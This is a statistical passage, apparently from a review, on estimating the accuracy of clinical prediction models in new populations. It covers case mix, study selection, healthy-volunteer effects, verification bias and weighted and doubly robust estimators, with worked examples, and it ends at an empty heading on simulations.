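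If the causes of an outcome become more or less common, a model stays calibrated only if its predicted risk is right for each combination of covariates. Suppose 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have the outcome, and a model that ignores age predicts a 14% risk for everyone. In a trial with 80% younger patients, exactly 14% have the outcome, so the model is calibrated. In a clinic with 40% younger patients, 22% have it, so the model's predicted risk is too low on average.

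*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* argues more broadly that neither choice is likely to hold in practice. It considers one yes-or-no marker, such as a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. People develop the disease if they have a cause that every case requires, plus either the marker or an alternative cause. The positive predictive value is the share of people with the required cause, so it carries over only if that share is the same in both populations. Sensitivity carries over only if the prevalence of alternative causes changes in proportion to the odds of having the marker. There is no simple condition for specificity.

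In the paper's worked example, 25% of the study population have the marker, 30% have the required cause and 15% have an alternative cause, which gives a disease prevalence of 10.9%. In the deployment population these shares are 30%, 40% and 20%, and the prevalence is 17.6%. Someone who knows only the new prevalence could assume that the predictive values stay the same. They could instead assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which means multiplying everyone's odds of disease by 1.75, the ratio of the two populations' overall odds. A third option, from the paper, is to multiply the odds of the marker and both causes by the single factor that produces the new prevalence, here 1.44.

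| | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value in the study | 0.300 | 0.955 |
| True value in deployment | 0.400 | 0.920 |
| Estimate, same predictive values | 0.300 | 0.955 |
| Estimate, same sensitivity and specificity | 0.429 | 0.924 |
| Estimate, common odds ratio for all causes | 0.382 | 0.923 |

The common odds ratio comes closest for the positive predictive value, but it has an advantage in this example because all three shares rise together. The researchers also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of change, and no option was always best. Keeping the predictive values constant was exactly right when only the marker's frequency changed, while keeping sensitivity and specificity constant was never exactly right. The common odds ratio did better than both when the causes moved together, which the researchers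 think is usual.

These results come from simulations with a single marker, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a real model with many covariates. The paper still makes a fair point that using such a model unchanged in another country assumes that every cause it leaves out works the same way there, which is the same-outcome condition. This applies, for example, to QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk with up to 22 predictors.

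### Separating case mix from wrong coefficients

When a model's AUC falls in new data, the patients may simply be more alike. Alternatively, the model's coefficients, meaning the weights that it gives to the covariates, may be wrong for them. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the two explanations. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate the main one:

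1. Compute the model's predicted risk for each patient in the new data.
2. Draw a made-up outcome for each patient with that probability, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the outcome in about 30% of draws.
3. Calculate the AUC from the made-up outcomes, using at least 100 draws per patient.

The model-based c-statistic is the AUC that the model would have in the new population if its predictions were exactly right. Its difference from the AUC in the development data reflects case mix, while its difference from the AUC observed in the new data reflects wrong predictions. A clinic could calculate it before following anyone, because it requires no outcomes from the new population, but couldn't use it to check whether the predictions are right.

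Researchers can also refit the model's coefficients on the new data and recalculate the AUC, which shows roughly the highest AUC that a model with these covariates could reach there.

Nieboer and colleagues tested the benchmark on simulated data with one covariate. When the covariate varied less in the new population and its coefficient stayed correct, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89, which correctly indicated that the fall was due to case mix. In another simulation, the covariate's standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 while its true coefficient fell from 3 to 2. The AUC stayed at 0.92 because the wider spread and the weaker effect cancelled exactly (3 × 1 = 2 × 1.5). The benchmark was 0.96, and the gap between it and the AUC showed that the model's coefficient was wrong. Refitting the model did not reveal the error, because any positive coefficient on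 a single covariate ranks the patients in the same order. A researcher who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the model with the wrong coefficient.

A model predicting death within six months of a brain injury had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In two of those studies the AUC was almost the same, 0.68 and 0.69, but the benchmarks were 0.69 and 0.77, so the model did about as well as it could in the first study and much worse than it should have in the second.

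Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied the benchmark on a larger scale, testing 104 published models in 158 comparisons with clinical trial data. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.64 in the trials, and the median benchmark was 0.68. About half of the fall in discrimination came from a narrower case mix. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), nearly all of it did, with a median AUC of 0.70 and a benchmark of 0.71. Researchers generally expect trials to have a narrower case mix than everyday practice, so a trial's AUC will often be too low, even when the model has other faults.

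Debray and colleagues first measure how much the two sets of patients differ, then assess the prediction model in the new data, and then use the differences to interpret its performance. To measure the differences, they fit a second model that predicts which data set a patient came from. They also compare the two sets on the linear predictor, the weighted sum of covariates that a regression model turns into a probability. If the linear predictor varies more in the new patients, the AUC should rise. If its mean is higher or lower, the outcome should be correspondingly more or less common.

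A thrombosis model had an AUC of 0.79 in the development data and 0.76, 0.82 and 0.85 in three validation sets. In the set with nearly the same case mix as the development data, the AUC barely changed, but the predicted risks were too high because only 16% of patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development data. In the hospital set, the AUC was highest, but the predicted risks were too low. A good AUC in a new population therefore doesn't show that the predicted risks are accurate there.

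A model's Brier score can stay stable even when its predicted risks are wrong for new patients. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 patients from outside the development group. The AUC was 0.708 in development and 0.718 in the outside patients, and the Brier scores were 0.215 and 0.207. Yet the outside patients' actual odds of the complication were only about a third of what the model predicted. Since 25% of them had the complication, a forecast of 25% for everyone would have scored 0.1875, better than the model. The lower incidence should have improved the Brier score, but the overestimated risks offset the improvement.

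Benchmarks can explain a model's AUC once it has been measured, but its AUC in a new setting is still hard to predict. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* that a model's AUC varies so much between validations that its value in a new setting is highly uncertain, and that existing methods understate this uncertainty.

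### Measures for a stated population

An alternative is to treat the AUC as a quantity that belongs to a particular population, and to estimate it for the population where people will use the model. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, showed how to do this when researchers have outcomes only for the study. The AUC averages over pairs, so each pair's weight is the product of two density ratios:

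deployment AUC = Σ w(xᵢ) w(xⱼ) × [1 if g(xᵢ) > g(xⱼ), otherwise 0] / Σ w(xᵢ) w(xⱼ),

where i runs over study participants with the outcome, j runs over those without it, and g is the predicted risk. With the earlier weights of 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones, a pair of older patients counts 9 and a pair of younger ones 0.25, so the weights vary 36-fold between pairs and only 6-fold between people. Because the formula requires overlap, it can't recover the clinic's AUC of 5/6 from the trial that enrolled only people with risks between 25% and 75%.

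*An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) extends the idea to cases where researchers have only summary figures for the deployment population, such as its average age. The method can also make AUCs from several studies comparable by estimating each for the same population. The paper applies it to stair-climbing power as a predictor of six-month survival in advanced lung cancer. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) adjusts the true and false positive rates at a series of thresholds and calculates the AUC from them.

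Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, derived estimators that combine data from several studies for all the measures in this section except calibration. They also simulated what happens without adjustment. In each run they generated 2,000 people with five correlated covariates. People with high or extreme covariates were more likely to join one of three studies, and the rest, 366 on average, represented the deployment population. About 82% of the study participants had the outcome, compared with 75% of the deployment population. The model was a logistic regression that left out the squared terms in the true formula. They set the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity was highest among study participants.

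Over 1,000 runs, the estimates from the pooled study data were off by 6% to 200% of the true value across all six measures (sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values, the AUC and the Brier score). The adjusted estimates were nearly unbiased for every measure. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the simulation with correctly specified models.

None of the six measures can exceed 1, so an estimate can be 200% too high, or three times the true value, only if the true value is at most one third. Relative errors also depend on how researchers express a measure. If a model's specificity is 0.90 and a study gives 0.95, the error is about 6%. Expressed as a false positive rate, the study gives 5% instead of 10%, an error of 50%. The absolute difference is five percentage points either way, which at a prevalence of 5% means 47 or 48 more false alarms per 1,000 patients than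 the study's figure implies. Researchers who compare how far different measures move should also give the absolute differences, as the same paper does for lung cancer screening, where the sensitivity moved much more than the AUC.

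## What does selection into a study add?

In the examples so far, the trial simply had more younger patients than the clinic. In practice, such differences build up over several steps between the clinic and the study dataset, and each step shifts different covariates. Some steps also depend on unrecorded variables or on the outcome itself, and in those cases knowing the clinic's mix of covariates is not enough to correct the score.

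### From the waiting room to the data file

Investigators first decide who may join a study. Cancer trials commonly exclude people over 75 and people with anaemia, heart, kidney or liver disease, uncontrolled diabetes or an earlier cancer. *Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* describes an analysis that applied such criteria to more than 125,000 patients in the Alberta Cancer Registry. The criteria excluded 38% of them, and age alone excluded 25%.

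Older people are scarce in other trials too. *Underrepresentation of Elderly People in Randomised Controlled Trials* compared trial reports for four common drugs with French insurance records of the people who take them. Only 2% of the reports had at least as large a share of participants aged 75 or over as in practice. In 58% of the reports, the share aged 65 or over was less than half the share in practice. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* covered 52 studies that compared trial participants with everyday patients. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that the participants were unrepresentative or that the differences might matter. Everyday heart patients were older, sicker and more often female than those in the major trials, and they received the recommended treatments less often.

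Investigators also choose the study sites, which affects participants' income, the illnesses common among them and how local doctors treat them. For example, the developers of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and critics later found that it generalised poorly when hospitals across the United States used it (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*).

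The next steps are invitation and consent. Burnell, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2011), in *Impact on mortality and cancer incidence rates of using random invitation*, examined both steps in a British trial of ovarian cancer screening. To get a representative sample, the investigators invited 1.24 million women at random from health authority registers and did not let women volunteer on their own initiative. About 25% of the invited women replied that they would like to take part, and 16% joined.

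The researchers gave each woman in England a deprivation score based on her postcode, with higher scores for poorer areas. The average was 21.6 for England, 24.7 for the women invited and 19.6 for those who joined. The choice of sites made the invited group poorer than the country, probably because many centres were in cities, and consent then made the participants richer than the country. These effects partly cancelled, so comparing the participants with England as a whole would understate how strongly consent depended on deprivation.

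Researchers then drop participants whose records are incomplete. *Association of ultra-processed food consumption with cardiovascular mortality in the US population* used data from PLCO, an American trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer with nearly 155,000 participants. It excluded 34,401 people, about 22%, who did not complete a diet questionnaire, and another 4,841 whose questionnaires were invalid. After these exclusions, a model that uses diet is tested only on people who completed a valid questionnaire. Missing records don't always matter much. In the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, 955 of the 1,319 patients who declined randomisation had complete covariates, and earlier work had found that adjusting for the missing data made little difference.

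Finally, researchers need to learn each participant's outcome. People who move house or become too ill to attend tend to drop out, so those with known outcomes may be healthier and more settled than the full group that joined. Outcomes can also be reported late. Burnell and colleagues note that a cancer can take up to three years to reach the British registries, so they counted only cancers diagnosed at least three and a half years before their last update. Researchers who scored a cancer model without waiting would count many people with recent cancers as cancer-free.

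### Healthy volunteers

People who join prevention and screening trials are usually healthier than other people of the same age, which epidemiologists call the healthy volunteer effect. They measure it by dividing the number of deaths among participants by the number expected at national death rates. Pinsky, Miller and colleagues (2007) did this in *Evidence of a healthy volunteer effect* for PLCO, whose participants were 55 to 74 years old. The British trial enrolled women aged 50 to 74.

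| Deaths as a percentage of the number expected | PLCO | British ovarian trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All causes | 43 | 37 |
| All causes, first year | 31 | 19 |
| All causes, seventh year | 48 | 49 |
| Cancer, except those the trial studied | 56 | 56 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 37 | 31 |
| Respiratory disease | 34 | 22 |
| Digestive disease | 34 | 27 |

PLCO let people volunteer, and its women had 38% of the expected deaths, almost the same as in the British trial, which invited women at random. Random invitation therefore did little to prevent this selection, because the invited women still chose whether to accept.

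The effect is strongest at the start because people who are already seriously ill seldom join a screening trial. The trial sample is therefore less typical of the population for a model that predicts death within one year than for one that predicts death within seven. Deaths from particular causes in the British trial also suggest how selection worked. Deaths from mental and behavioural disorders, which include dementia, were only 7% of the expected number, and Burnell and colleagues suggest that the need for informed consent contributed. Breast cancer deaths in the first year were 5% of the expected number, since women with persistent or recurrent disease could not join.

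A model can appear more accurate in a study whose participants are healthier than the population, even if its predictions are wrong for those participants. At national rates, about 6% of the British participants would have died during follow-up, but only 2.3% did. Suppose a model gives every woman a 6% risk of death. Its Brier score is 0.057 in a population with national death rates and 0.023 in the trial. The trial score is lower, and so better, although the predicted risk is 2.7 times too high for the trial's women.

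The size of the effect also depends on which outcome a model predicts. The British participants had as many new breast cancers as expected from national rates but only 43% of the expected breast cancer deaths. Burnell and colleagues suggest that women who join a screening trial also attend breast screening, which finds cancers early and may find some that would never have caused harm. For these women, a model based on national rates would accurately predict the number of breast cancer diagnoses but overestimate deaths from the disease more than twofold.

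Measured covariates explain only part of the effect. When Pinsky and colleagues adjusted PLCO for demographic differences, the ratio rose from 38% to 54% for women and from 46% to 55% for men. This closed about a quarter of the gap for women and a sixth for men. In the British trial, deaths were 30% of the expected number in the least deprived fifth of participants and 52% in the most deprived fifth. No reweighting of the five groups can give a figure above 52%, so differences in deprivation can't explain the whole shortfall in deaths. Data on smoking and earlier illnesses might explain more. But people with the same demographic covariates had different death rates inside and outside these trials, so the same-outcome condition failed for those covariates.

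### Joining for reasons tied to the outcome

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with the same age, blood pressure and other recorded covariates, 300 will have a heart attack over the next ten years. Only a third of those 300 join a study, because some of them already feel breathless, which nobody records, and don't want extra hospital visits. Half of the other 700 join.

| | Join | Don't join |
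| --- | --- | --- |
| Will have a heart attack | 100 | 200 |
| Won't have one | 350 | 350 |
| Risk | 22% | 36% |

Among people with these covariates, the risk is 22% in the study, 30% in the whole group and 36% among those who did not take part. A model that predicts 22% for everyone in the group has a Brier score of 0.17 in the study and 0.25 among the non-participants. Matching on covariates can't reduce this difference, because the covariates already match exactly.

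Liu and colleagues tested how much bias remains when researchers know only some of the causes of selection. They simulated populations, controlled who entered the study, and then hid some of the variables that determined selection. A researcher might know people's income and education but not whether they are disabled. Weighting participants by the remaining variables left the estimated log loss 0.03 too low on average. (Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so a model that always says 50% scores 0.69.) When they simulated selection on real records from All of Us, a large American health cohort, the weighted estimate was 0.01 too low.

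These averages are small, but Liu and colleagues included only prediction tasks for which the loss was noticeably higher in the population than in the sample, so the figures do not describe a typical model. The errors also varied widely. In the artificial data, one estimate in twenty was too low by 0.11 or more.

### The participation identity

If a study sits inside a cohort that represents the deployment population, a simple identity gives the exact effect of selection:

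study loss − cohort loss = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the cohort that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of the loss over the whole cohort, and ρ is the correlation between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the loss. Meng (2018) derived this formula in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* for the average of any quantity in a sample, and here the quantity is the loss.

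To derive this, let R be 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else. The study loss is the cohort mean of R × loss, divided by f. Subtracting the cohort loss leaves the covariance of R and the loss, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which becomes √((1 − f)/f) when divided by f. This derivation does not require the same-outcome condition or overlap, which the earlier covariance formula needs.

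Suppose that a model is wrong for 10% of a cohort, that a tenth of the cohort takes part in a study, and that the correlation ρ between taking part and the model being wrong is −0.05. The standard deviation of the yes-or-no error is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The gap between the error rates in the study and the cohort is −0.05 × √(0.9/0.1) × 0.3 = −0.045, so the error rate in the study is 5.5%.

Even a correlation of −0.05 means that people for whom the model is wrong join about half as often as the others (5.5% against 10.5%). In a cohort of 10,000, the model is wrong for 1,000 people, of whom 55 join, and right for 9,000, of whom 945 join. At these values of f and the error rate, ρ can't go below −0.11, because at that point nobody for whom the model is wrong joins and the study sample contains no errors.

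For a given ρ and σ, the gap grows as participation falls. The factor √((1 − f)/f) is 1.3 for the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, where 37% of eligible patients accepted randomisation, and 2.3 for the British ovarian trial. By one estimate, 3% of breast cancer patients join a trial, which would make the factor 5.7.

The identity includes the fraction of the cohort that participates, but not the number of participants. In the example, the study's error of 4.5 percentage points is as large as the typical chance error in a random sample of about 44 people, whether the study has 1,000 participants from a cohort of 10,000 or 100,000 from a cohort of a million. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between answering and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible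 voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Researchers can't estimate ρ from the study alone, because it has data only on people who took part. Meng could calculate it only after the election, when the true vote was known. He suggests using values from past elections as a guide to future ones. Similarly, researchers who test prediction models could learn typical values from cohorts that also followed the people who declined, as the Coronary Artery Surgery Study did.

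Meng also extended the identity to weighted averages, where ρ is the correlation between each person's weight (0 for non-participants) and the loss, and the factor becomes √((1 − f + CV²)/f). CV is the standard deviation of the participants' weights divided by their mean. Weighting usually brings ρ closer to zero, but unequal weights always make the square-root factor larger.

The earlier example, in which 1,000 of 5,000 eligible patients joined the trial, shows both effects if unrecorded frailty again raises the model's error rate to 30% among the older patients who did not join. The true error rate over all 5,000 patients is then 19.6%.

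| | Estimated error | Gap | ρ | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted | 8.0% | −11.6 points | −0.146 | 2 |
| Weighted by age | 14.0% | −5.6 points | −0.047 | 3 |

Weighting by age removes about two thirds of the correlation but only about half of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from frailty.

### Assuming how far the outcomes differ

When researchers suspect that the same-outcome condition fails, they can assume a failure of a given size and recalculate the score. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this with an exponential tilt model. Under this model, the odds of a yes-or-no outcome for people with given covariates are e^η times as high in the deployment population as in the study. The same-outcome condition holds if η is 0, and a positive η means that people with the same covariates are at higher risk in the deployment population.

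In the example, the odds of a heart attack were 100 to 350 among people who joined the study and 200 to 350 among those who didn't, so e^η is 2 and η is 0.69. Among people with the same covariates, the odds of staying out were 2 to 1 for those who would have a heart attack and 1 to 1 for the others, so e^η is also the ratio of these odds. An exponential tilt is therefore equivalent to selection that depends on the outcome as well as the covariates.

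For a chosen η, researchers can estimate the loss as follows:

1. Use the study to estimate the risk p for each combination of covariates.
2. For each person in the deployment sample, multiply the odds by e^η, which gives a new risk p′ = e^η p / (1 + p(e^η − 1)).
3. Calculate the expected loss of the model's prediction if the person's risk is p′.
4. Average these losses over the deployment sample.

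In a nested design, only the non-participants' losses depend on η, because the participants' outcomes are known. Because no data can show which value of η is right, Steingrimsson and colleagues choose a plausible range for how common the outcome is in the deployment population and find the values of η that produce that range.

They tried this on the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, with the usual roles reversed. The study population was the 430 patients who declined randomisation and had surgery. The deployment population was the 337 randomised patients who had surgery, and the analysis used their covariates but not their outcomes. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for death within ten years to a random half of the 430 and used the other half to evaluate it. Ten-year mortality among the 430 was 18.6%. Halving this rate to 9.3% or doubling it to 37.2% corresponds to η values of about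 −0.95 and 1.25, which multiply the odds of death by 0.39 and 3.5. Over this range, the estimated Brier score among the randomised patients ran from 0.11 to 0.27.

Much of this range has little to do with the quality of the model. A forecast that gave every patient the assumed average mortality would score 0.084 when mortality is 9.3% and 0.234 when it is 37.2%, a range almost as wide. The model scored worse than this forecast at both ends, though a doctor would have to know the true mortality to make that forecast. The model was probably also overfitted, because it had about 22 coefficients fitted to only about 40 deaths.

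The method uses the same η for everyone, although older people who feel ill may be more reluctant to join than younger people who do. The result also depends on the range of outcome rates the researchers choose. A range from half to double the study's rate is too narrow for applying a mortality model from a screening trial to the general population, since the general population's death rate was about 2.7 times that of the participants in the British trial.

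### Sampling on the outcome

Researchers sometimes deliberately choose participants by outcome. If a disease is rare and a predictor is expensive to measure, such as a genetic test, they may test everyone in a cohort who developed the disease and only a few of those who didn't. In a nested case-control study, they match each person who developed the disease (a case) with one or more controls, drawn from the people who were still under follow-up and free of the disease when the case developed it.

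Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, measured how selection affects the estimated accuracy of BOADICEA, a breast cancer risk model. They had data on the whole Rotterdam Study cohort and drew nested case-control samples from it.

| | Full cohort | Sample, unweighted | Sample, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
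| C-index | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Observed cancers divided by predicted cancers | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |

The unweighted ratio is about 11 times too high because the samples kept the women with cancer and left out most of the others. The model also predicted too few cancers even in the full cohort, but nobody could separate this fault from the effect of the sampling using the unweighted sample alone.

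The change in the C-index is harder to explain, since picking cases and controls at random doesn't change the AUC. One reason is that the controls are not a random sample of the women without cancer. A woman followed for longer can be a control for more cases, so she is more likely to be chosen. Another likely reason is that this C-index also compares pairs of cases, checking whether the woman with the higher predicted risk developed cancer first. Pairs of cases make up at most about 0.5% of the pairs compared in a cohort of 100 cases and 9,900 other women, but about a third in a sample of 100 cases and 100 controls, and they are probably harder to put in order.

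Researchers can correct for this selection by weighting each woman by 1 divided by her chance of being in the sample. Suppose each case gets one control from about 5,000 available women. A woman who was available as a control for 200 cases had a 3.9% chance of being chosen, so her weight is about 25. A woman who was available for only 50 had a 1% chance, so her weight is about 100. Cases get a weight of 1 if the sample includes all of them. This works because the researchers chose the sample and know each woman's chance of selection, whereas nobody knows the chance that a given volunteer joins a trial.

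### Checking the outcome for only some patients

Suppose a model flags people who may have a cancer, and only a biopsy can show whether they do. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flags but only 10% of the rest. If researchers then measure the model's accuracy using only the patients with biopsy results, their estimate will have verification bias.

In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have the cancer. The model flags 80 of them and 180 of the 900 healthy people.

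| | Everyone | Patients with a biopsy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 720 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 80% | 29% |
| Error rate | 20% | 54% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 31% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 97% |

The data leave out most of the cancers that the model missed, so sensitivity looks much too high. They also leave out most of the healthy people whom the model correctly left unflagged, so specificity looks much too low. The predictive values are right because each one concerns only flagged or only unflagged people, and within each group doctors chose patients for biopsy regardless of whether they had cancer.

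Counting each unflagged patient with a biopsy ten times restores all the true figures. This correction fails if doctors also biopsy unflagged patients who look ill in ways nobody records. The unflagged patients with biopsies would then have cancer more often than other unflagged patients, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low.

### When the study changes the outcomes

A study can also change what happens to its participants. Suppose a model predicts people's risk of a heart attack if they are not treated, so that doctors can decide whom to treat. If some people in the validation data received an effective drug, fewer of them had heart attacks than if they had gone untreated, so a correct model appears to overestimate risk.

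Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated this 10,000 times for each of several patterns of treatment. Each simulated validation set had 1,000 people, about 20% of whom would have the outcome if untreated. In the patterns below, about half the people received a treatment, which halved their odds of the outcome unless stated otherwise.

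| Who received treatment | Observed outcomes divided by predicted | C-index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| People chosen at random, as in a trial | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Mostly people at high risk | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Mostly people at high risk, with a larger effect at higher risk | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nearly everyone with a risk above 18% | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Random treatment makes the predicted risks look too high but hardly changes the ranking of patients. If doctors treat mainly high-risk patients, treatment brings these patients' risks closer to everyone else's, and the C-index falls by up to 0.08. These errors make the model look worse than it is, whereas healthy volunteers made the Brier score look too good in the earlier example.

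In a randomised trial, researchers can leave out the treated group. In the simulation, this gave the correct ratio of observed to predicted outcomes (1.00) and the correct C-index (0.67), but it discarded half the data. If doctors choose whom to treat, leaving out treated people removes many high-risk patients. Researchers can then weight each untreated person by 1 divided by their chance of remaining untreated, which raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.66 when treatment went mostly to people at high risk. Weighting didn't help when nearly everyone above a risk threshold was treated, because too few high-risk people remained untreated to represent those who were treated. When an unrecorded factor strongly affected both treatment and outcome, excluding treated people and weighting the rest made the results worse, lowering the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes from 0.76 to 0.38.

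Researchers don't need to remove the effect of treatment if the treatments are part of usual care in the deployment population and the model is meant to predict outcomes under that care. In that case, Pajouheshnia and colleagues regard differences in treatment between studies as ordinary differences in case mix.

Closer follow-up can change which outcomes are recorded even if it doesn't change anyone's health. *Comorbidity in Midlife and Cancer Outcomes* reports that PLCO's staff contacted participants every year, searched the National Death Index and reviewed possible deaths from the four cancers without knowing which group the person was in. A clinic that relies on its own records will miss some events. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of heart attack and a trial records every heart attack, but 30% of the clinic's patients who have one go to another hospital and never report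 it. The clinic's records then show a rate of 14%, and the model appears to overestimate risk by over 40%. The trial's 20% is still the right figure for patients' risk of a heart attack, but the clinic would use 14% to estimate how many its own staff will have to treat.

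## How can accuracy be estimated before outcomes are known in the deployment population?

Researchers can tell how biased a naive estimate is only by comparing it with a better one. If the clinic has no outcome data, the better estimate has to combine the trial participants' covariates and outcomes with the covariates of a sample of the clinic's patients. The three ways to do this all assume the same-outcome condition and overlap.

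### Weighting the study cases

The deployment loss is the study mean of the density ratio times the loss, so an analyst who knew the density ratio could multiply each participant's loss by it and take the average. Measuring how common each combination of covariates is in each population is hard with more than a few covariates. Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore replace the density ratio with the odds that a case belongs to the deployment sample. The analyst pools the two samples and fits a participation model, such as a logistic regression, which predicts from the covariates whether a case came from the study. If p(x) is the predicted probability for covariates x, the weight is

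o(x) = (1 − p(x)) / p(x),

and the weighting estimate is

Σ o(xᵢ) × Lᵢ / n_dep,

where the sum runs over the study cases, Lᵢ is the loss for case i and n_dep is the size of the deployment sample.

In the two-group example, suppose the clinic supplies the ages of 1,000 randomly chosen patients.

| | Trial patients | Clinic patients | Odds | Trial errors | Weighted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
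| Younger | 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Older | 200 | 600 | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 80 | 140 |

Dividing 140 by 1,000 gives the clinic's true error rate of 14%. The odds equal the density ratio here because the two samples are the same size. If the clinic supplied only 500 patients, the odds would be 0.25 and 1.5 and the weighted errors would total 70, which is still 14% of 500. So the analyst doesn't need to know what fraction of its patients the clinic sampled.

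In a nested design, the analyst weights each participant's error by 1/p(x), adds up the weighted errors, and divides by the size of the whole cohort. In the earlier cohort of 5,000, 800 of the 2,000 younger patients and 200 of the 3,000 older ones joined the trial, so their weights are 2.5 and 15. The weighted errors add up to 700, or 14% of 5,000.

### Why the model under test can be wrong

The participation model has to be right, but the prediction model does not, because the analyst uses its predictions only to calculate losses. Suppose a faulty model predicts a 10% risk of a heart attack for every older patient, while their true risk is 20% in both the trial and the clinic. Their average Brier loss is then 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17 in both places, so the trial gives the faulty model's correct loss for older patients in the clinic, even though a correct model would have scored 0.16.

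Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that the same-outcome condition must hold, but nobody needs to know the equation linking outcomes to covariates. This is why weighting worked as well for the incorrect straight-line model as for the correct curved one in their simulation.

The test cases have to be separate from the cases used to fit the model. If the model comes from outside the study, every participant can be a test case.

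### Modelling the loss

An analyst can also estimate how large the loss is for each kind of case and then average over the clinic's patients. This needs a loss model, h(x), which the analyst fits to the study cases to predict a case's loss from its covariates. Morrison and colleagues call the result the conditional loss estimator:

Σ h(xⱼ) / n_dep,

where the sum now runs over the deployment sample. In the example, h is 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and (400 × 5% + 600 × 20%) / 1,000 is again 14%. With only two groups, this always agrees with weighting. The two methods give different answers when there are many covariates, or continuous ones such as blood pressure, because the analyst then has to rely on models that smooth over similar cases.

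For a yes-or-no outcome and the Brier score, the analyst needs only an estimate q(x) of the risk at each x, since

h(x) = q(x) × (1 − g(x))² + (1 − q(x)) × g(x)².

If the model under test predicts 30% for a patient whose estimated risk, q, is 40%, her expected squared-error loss is 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25. The exponential tilt method gives the same calculation when η is 0. The analyst has to estimate q from the study's outcomes, separately from the model under test, because using the model's own predictions as q would give the score the model would have if all its predicted risks were correct.

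### Combining the two

Morrison and colleagues also derived an estimator that uses both models:

{ Σ h(xⱼ) + Σ o(xᵢ) × [Lᵢ − h(xᵢ)] } / n_dep.

The first sum runs over the deployment sample and gives the conditional loss estimate. The second runs over the study cases and corrects that estimate with the weighted differences between the actual losses and those h predicted. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because in large samples it is right if either the participation model or the loss model is right.

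Suppose one analyst wrongly gives everybody a weight of 1, and another wrongly assumes a 10% error rate at every age.

| Weights | Loss model | Average of h over the clinic | Correction | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (0.5 and 3) | Right (5% and 20%) | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| Right | Wrong (10% for all) | 10% | +4 points | 14% |
| Wrong (1 for all) | Right | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% | −2 points | 8% |

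If the loss model is right, actual losses differ from predicted losses only by chance, so the correction is zero on average whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted study cases have the same mix of cases as the clinic, so the correction removes exactly the loss model's error. If both are wrong in this way, the result is the naive estimate.

The remaining bias is the product of the two models' errors, summed over the kinds of case. Suppose both models are half as wrong as in the table's last row, with weights of 0.75 and 2 and assumed error rates of 7.5% and 15%. The estimate is then 12.5%, with a bias of 1.5 points, a quarter of the earlier 6 points. Weighting alone would give 11%, and the loss model alone would give 12%.

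This matters for analysts who fit the two models with machine learning. When the data grow sixteenfold, the chance error in an average falls to a quarter of its size, but the error of a flexible model usually falls more slowly. Analysts who rely on a single flexible model can't use the standard confidence interval, because the model's error may be larger than the chance error. With the doubly robust estimator, the interval is valid if each model's error falls by slightly more than half when the data grow sixteenfold, because the product of the two errors then falls faster than the chance error.

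### How the estimators did in a simulation

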